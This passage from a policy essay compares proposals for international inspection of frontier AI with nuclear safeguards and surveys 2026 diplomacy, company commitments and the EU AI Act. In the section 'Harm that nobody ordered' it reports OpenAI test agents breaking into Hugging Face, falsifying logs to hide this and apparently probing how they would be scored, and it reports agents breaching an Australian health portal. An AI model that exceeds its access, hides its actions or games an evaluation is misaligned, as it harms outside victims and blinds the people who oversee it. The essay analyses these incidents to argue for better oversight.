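Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began would be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The clause applies equally to every signatory, but its length is set to protect the lead of the strongest ones. A longer notice period would make the limit more secure but would give the leaders less protection against being overtaken.

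### Red lines without inspectors

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published a much narrower set of proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Each wrote from their own country's perspective. Both are members of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have convened since 2019.

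Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Reuters reported both proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which The Straits Times published.

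That headline uses "safeguards" in its everyday sense. The report describes no agency, no inspectors and nothing to count. Its proposals are more like the crisis agreements of the Cold War than the IAEA's work, and they deal with the military uses that a civilian agency would leave out.

A rule about who gives the order to attack would be difficult to inspect in any case. It governs a decision in the chain of command, and an inspector who saw a human approval step in the software one day could not know whether it was still there the next. Jiang's hotline would be used after something goes wrong, when one government needs to tell the other that an attack was an accident, and it would work only if someone answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the usefulness of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident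 of February 2023.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who is inspected | Who inspects | What is counted | Who may refuse | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Governments, on their rules for AI | An international organisation | Whether the rules meet a standard | Any state, at a cost in trade | Excluded |
| Baker | A few leading countries | An independent auditor approves runs | Chips and high-risk training runs | Left to negotiation | Included in one example |
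| Belfield | National regulators and, through them, companies | National auditors, monitored by an international agency | Chips, large training runs, models' test results | Any state, at the cost of chip imports | National rules address companies |
| Scher and colleagues | Every party, including the United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Chip clusters, training runs, research | No party may refuse routine checks; the two council members hold vetoes | No exception in the articles on chips and training |
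| Finke | All signatories | Left to other proposals | Computation used in training | Any signatory may leave on four months' notice | Among the risks to be reduced |
| Sisson and Jiang | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Does not arise | The whole subject |

None of these plans copies the NPT's two classes exactly, because none lists countries that may build whatever they like while inspectors visit the rest. Belfield's plan comes closest, since exporters would decide who gets the chips, allies would build the strongest systems, and the chips agreement is named after the NPT. But a country's status would depend on its regulation, which it can change, and the leading states would have to regulate too.

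Baker's example is closest to the American-Soviet treaties, because the leading states bind themselves and others matter mainly as possible latecomers. The draft by Scher and colleagues works like an arms control treaty between the United States and China, with each side's inspectors in the other's data centres. For everyone else it is more like the NPT, with two privileged members, and it denies chips to countries that stay out.

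Which states an agency should inspect depends largely on the danger it is meant to prevent. If the worry is that terrorists or small states will get dangerous systems, it makes some sense to concentrate on stopping the spread of chips and models, with less concern for the states that already have them. If the worry is that the most advanced system will escape control or upset the balance between great powers, inspectors need to be where developers are building that system, and an agency with voluntary offers would be inspecting the wrong countries.

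### The inequality complaint

Scher and colleagues make the most direct case against voluntary offers. They considered letting states submit chips for monitoring voluntarily, which they admit would be politically easier, but concluded that it probably could not provide enough assurance. Some owners would refuse, and even if the United States and China both took part, each would assume that the other was hiding chips.

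Such suspicion did little harm to the NPT, because nobody relied on the voluntary offers to limit the five nuclear powers' weapons. A limit on AI would fail much faster if the leading states suspected each other of cheating, so this argument is based on their own security rather than on fairness to other states.

The Chinese government has a different complaint, about chips. According to The Straits Times, it argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Belfield would answer that any state can qualify for chips by regulating its industry, and that his proposed agency would also promote research and share the benefits. That answer is reasonable if the certifiers are impartial, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's different treatment of India and Pakistan is a reason to doubt that they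 would be.

Countries with no frontier developers also object that others write the rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The body did not recommend creating an AI agency at that stage.

Other sceptics doubt the nuclear analogy for reasons unrelated to equality. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University thinks the inspection record of arms control offers only limited guidance for AI. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI needs mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly, and independent checks that do not expose a model's inner workings or trade secrets.

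The draft by Scher and colleagues is open to a new form of the inequality complaint. They say their two-member council emulates the IAEA's board of governors, which has 35 members, most of them states without nuclear weapons. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, might get no seat. The drafters suggest that Taiwan follow the same approach it uses for nuclear inspections, where the IAEA inspects its facilities under an arrangement with the United States although Taiwan is outside the NPT.

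They defend the small council by arguing that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China, and that a small group can act quickly when technology changes. The council could add members and invite other governments to join its debates and see sensitive information. They expect other states to join the agreement out of fear of superintelligence, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

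This is a fair defence of starting with a small council, and the draft is more equal than the NPT where it matters most for inspection, because the strongest states accept the same limits as everyone else. It is weaker on how the council would grow. The draft deliberately leaves membership to negotiation, based on the advantages each country could offer, which is much as India obtained its nuclear exception.

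## How the leading AI states have responded to inspection, 2025 to 2026

An agency inspecting the most advanced AI development would have to do most of its work in the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *The US hosts the majority of GPU cluster performance, followed by China* (2025) that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters and could easily have missed unannounced Chinese ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* listed 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

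The two countries together account for about 90% of computing power in that count, not far below the five nuclear-weapon states' 98% share of separated civilian plutonium. Computing power is harder to assign to a country, though. Inspectors can find plutonium in a French store whoever owns it, but a Chinese company may train a model on chips it rents in a third country, so inspectors would need to know who was using each data centre.

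American policy increasingly favours keeping AI hardware in the country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That week President Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

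Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster. If McGuire is right, Beijing has a strong reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

### Harm that nobody ordered

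In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by using software tools on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were built with OpenAI models, and OpenAI was running them in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

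Neither OpenAI nor any government seems to have wanted this attack. Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect deliberate acts by governments. Analysts who applied the same approach to AI might have asked which governments or criminal groups would want to attack Hugging Face, and would probably have overlooked an American company's safety test. An inspector who checked whether the agents could reach the outside world would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

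The main difference between the two cases is the risk of accidents. The IAEA can neglect the five nuclear powers with little harm because they already have arsenals, but a state's lead in AI does not make an accident there less likely. If anything, accidents should be more common in the leading states, because their companies train and test the most capable systems and run the most of them.

The victims of an AI company's mistakes may also be in another country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. In a milder case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The department processed none of them. Australia has a more direct interest in the inspection of American AI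 companies than Canada's commercial interest in the inspection of American reactors in 1967, because the companies' mistakes can damage Australia's own systems.

Experts disagree about what went wrong in these incidents. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on developers to initially isolate advanced models from external networks and to accept independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and reveal little about any risk to human survival.

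This disagreement matters little for deciding whom to inspect, because poor engineering and agents that look for a way out would both call for checks where the company runs its tests. It matters more for how long the checks would have to continue. An ordinary engineering fault can be fixed once, while agents that search for weaknesses might defeat the same containment after the model's next improvement.

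An inspectorate cannot ignore deliberate attacks, because governments also use AI to carry them out. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim may not be able to tell which has happened. An intruder that falsified logs would have looked much like a human hacker to Hugging Face. The evidence that showed what had happened was in OpenAI's own records, so a regime that opened a company's records only after somebody suspected the company would have started too late.

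Nuclear law has separate rules for accidents, and they treat the great powers more equally. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed a convention that requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. A second convention, adopted in 1994, requires members to report on the safety of their civilian power reactors and answer questions from other members. All five nuclear-weapon states joined both. They may have found this easier than accepting safeguards because neither convention requires inspections.

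AI incidents would be harder than nuclear accidents to police by notification alone. Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. An intrusion by AI agents leaves no airborne trace, and a company may not know that its own system is responsible.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 a group of national leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is available on the website of the President of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed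 certain capability thresholds.

The statement's published list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Russia is not on the list either, so none of the five nuclear-weapon states had signed. The statement remained open to other leaders.

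The text makes no exception for leading states. If governments adopted it as written, an American company would face the same testing as a German one. But it does not specify whether the new institution would send its own inspectors or check the work of national ones, and the word "explore" commits nobody to creating it. Most of the signatories also have no frontier developer to regulate, so the demands require little of them.

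By contrast, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and that this would be the main focus of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. That role gives Britain some reason not to sign one side's text beforehand.

In their October letter, the 400 scientists asked for less than an IAEA. They proposed an international body that would set standards for containing models with dangerous hacking ability and keep a registry of significant incidents, which it would eventually publish. This fits the July attack better than a body that counted chips would, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and a limit on the size of training runs would have applied to an earlier step.

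In November France led another declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined it, along with ten AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong.

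The companies named in these accounts as signatories of Macron's Paris Call are American, French and Canadian, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta had not signed, and neither had the American or Chinese government. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

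The criticism is fair, although American companies were accepting more inspection than their own government would. In 1967 it was the other way round, and President Johnson made the offer on behalf of American industry. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise access to their own models, but they cannot commit competitors that stay out or stop Washington from objecting.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

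The United States and China made their own arrangement that same week in September. After President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement did not define what would count as an incident.

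Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

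The choice of trigger matters. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hosting service and copied files without damaging anything. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have to call Beijing. Under Chan's, it might say nothing, and the Chinese would have to work out whether the break-in was American espionage or a faulty test.

Washington took a step towards Triolo's first condition in October. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told developers that they have a national security duty to report security incidents and repair the damage. But the announcement described no penalties and no way to monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The force is considering mandatory reporting rules and has 120 days to send the president its recommendations.

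Even a well-designed channel would carry only what each government chose to pass on. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), published in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, objects that the arrangement verifies nothing and leaves out every other country. It adds that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The channel could still be useful. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, for example, a call on 20 July 2026 to say "those were our agents" would have helped.

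On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under such an exchange, each country would still test its own models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent has said both that a human would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. Under the second, narrower version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose every target in it.

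Trump also said the two leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not gone into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

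Trump has been much clearer about what he will not accept. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that he would not let it happen. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration seems to distinguish limits that two leaders set for themselves from limits that others could check. By that distinction, an international inspectorate would be unacceptable even if its rules were mild.

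Xi's language has been softer. At the White House in September he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that he repeated the point in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China also supports international organisation in principle and has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own. But his government's actions suggest that he refuses inspection. China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris call, and it made no offer at either summit to let foreigners examine a Chinese laboratory. It may suspect that outside inspection, like American chip controls, would be a way of holding it back.

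### What developers let others examine

Although neither government has accepted international inspection, outsiders examine some American models. The closest equivalent to an IAEA inspection is testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Companies give it models before release, and its staff assess what the models can do and how people might misuse them.

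News reports in October 2026 said the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to share new models with the institute before release. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed itself after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The account rests on a report in the Telegraph. The companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

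Britain had no treaty to invoke when its institute lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1. A voluntary offer agreement would have given the institute more protection, since a state with such an agreement must normally give notice before it removes a plant or ends inspection. The institute got its access back because Britain is a close ally of the United States, and a Chinese or Brazilian institute could not count on the same result.

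Embedded evaluators would work inside a company over a long period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators on these terms, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The IAEA similarly keeps inspectors at large reprocessing plants, because a visitor who comes once a year sees only what the operator has prepared. Embedded evaluators might have noticed that test agents were exchanging messages they should not have been able to send. The company would decide whom to admit and what they could see, unless a contract or law required otherwise.

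In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted commitments on internal controls and external audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify their findings and enforce the rules.

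Under Kupor's version, an American official could overrule a company's auditor, but a foreign government would have to trust the American official. Soviet diplomats raised the same objection to Euratom in 1967. China also has a domestic system, which requires developers of public generative AI services to register them and pass security assessments. Other governments cannot check the results for themselves.

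The European Union is the exception. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order it off the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

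These powers cover American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A break-in during an internal test of an unreleased model might therefore fall outside most of its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, nevertheless said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

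| Arrangement | Who chooses what to examine | Who may refuse | Who may withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer agreement | The IAEA, from a list that the state draws up | The state, by leaving a facility off the list | The state, normally after notice |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute, among the models it receives | The developer, sometimes at Washington's request | The developer |
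| Embedded evaluators | The developer and the evaluators, by agreement | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Any company, since the accord is voluntary | Any signatory |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | No company lawfully, though it may go to court | The developer, by leaving the market |

Britain's institute, the embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors all depend on consent, as the voluntary offers do. Their legal basis is weaker, because no treaty fixes what they may examine or how much notice a company must give before withdrawing. But their inspections may be more substantial. The IAEA inspects one plutonium store in the United States, whereas the British institute tests some of the most advanced AI systems that American companies make.

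AI inspection also differs in who gives consent. The government consents to inspection of nuclear plants, whereas an AI developer offers access itself and the government can step in to stop it. Either the developer or the government can therefore refuse, although a company with customers in Europe has a reason to agree that no nuclear weapons laboratory ever had.

### Why the leaders might be spared

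Several causes of the nuclear exemption are already present in AI. The United States and China had the strongest AI systems before any international rule existed, just as the five nuclear-weapon states had the bomb before the NPT. Neither the United States nor China has made a binding promise about frontier AI that inspectors could test. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes closest, but neither government has published a text.

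Both states are also powerful enough to refuse. A threat to withhold chips or trade would work on a small state but hardly on the United States. Britain's experience suggests how the bargaining might go. When Washington cut off British access, Britain lobbied without making threats, and Washington relented.

Military secrecy may be a stronger obstacle to inspecting AI than it was to inspecting nuclear sites in 1967. A government could open a civilian power station to inspectors and keep a warhead factory closed because they were separate buildings, but a single AI model can both write a hospital's software and find security holes in an enemy's network. If the United States reused the wording of its nuclear offer, which excludes "activities with direct national security significance", it could plausibly exclude its best models. Bessent already describes the lead of American laboratories as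 the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Kupor argues that adversaries would continue if the United States slowed down, because there is no "magical kill switch". He is objecting to limits on development, and inspection need not slow anybody much. But his argument becomes harder to answer if inspectors can stop a release, because China could use the delay.

These causes could lead to something like the nuclear outcome. The United States and China would run their own regimes, describe the results to each other and perhaps invite visitors to a few chosen laboratories. Smaller countries that wanted advanced chips would accept stricter checks to get them.

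### Why the leaders might not be spared

The first argument against exempting the leading AI states from inspection is that accidents are most likely to start there. The nuclear exemption could last for decades because a kilogram of nuclear material missing from an American store did not threaten Canada. But the Hugging Face and Australian health portal incidents show that uninspected AI testing in one country can harm organisations elsewhere within days.

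Inspection would also protect the leading states themselves. Rogue agents could attack American hospitals and banks as easily as Chinese ones, and Clayton has already promised a "cop on the beat". This is a much better reason to inspect at home than Johnson had, though it supports domestic inspectors more directly than foreign ones. American inspectors' work could reassure China only if China believed they were competent and honest.

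Already having the technology is also a weaker argument for exemption in AI. The NPT could sort states by a date in 1967 because a warhead built by then would still be a weapon twenty years later. AI models become outdated much faster, and a rule about frontier AI would mostly apply to systems that nobody has yet built. An American government could argue that it needed to build those systems, but not that it already had them. The list of leading states might also change, and an exemption fixed by date would not settle how to treat a newcomer.

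A shortage of inspectors explains much of why the nuclear-weapon states are barely inspected, but with AI it would be a reason to inspect the leading states. Nuclear inspectors would have had hundreds of plants to visit in the five nuclear-weapon states, whereas a few companies do most frontier AI development. An agency with 50 skilled inspectors would get the most from them by sending them to those companies first. Recruiting them could be difficult, because the same companies would want to hire them, but sparing the leading states would save very little money.

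Secrecy need not rule out every check. An inspector can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet by examining the network, reading the logs and trying to send a message out. None of this requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a rival would most want to steal. Testing how good a model is at hacking would reveal much more. A treaty limited to containment and incident reporting would therefore require the two governments to disclose less than one that measured capabilities, and it would address the failure that occurred in July 2026.

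Political support for even this much is uncertain. The companies have been more willing than the US government to accept inspection, but they could change their position if a competitor gained an advantage by refusing. The EU can require inspection, but only for models on its market. A large accident might change minds in Washington and Beijing, but an accident that looked like a deliberate attack could just as easily make both governments close their laboratories to outsiders.

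As a compromise, the two governments could agree to report accidents to each other and leave all the checking to national authorities. This would be easier to negotiate than foreign inspection, but its main weakness would be its reliance on what companies know about themselves. In July 2026, there would have been nothing to report under such an agreement until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, a week after the attack ended.
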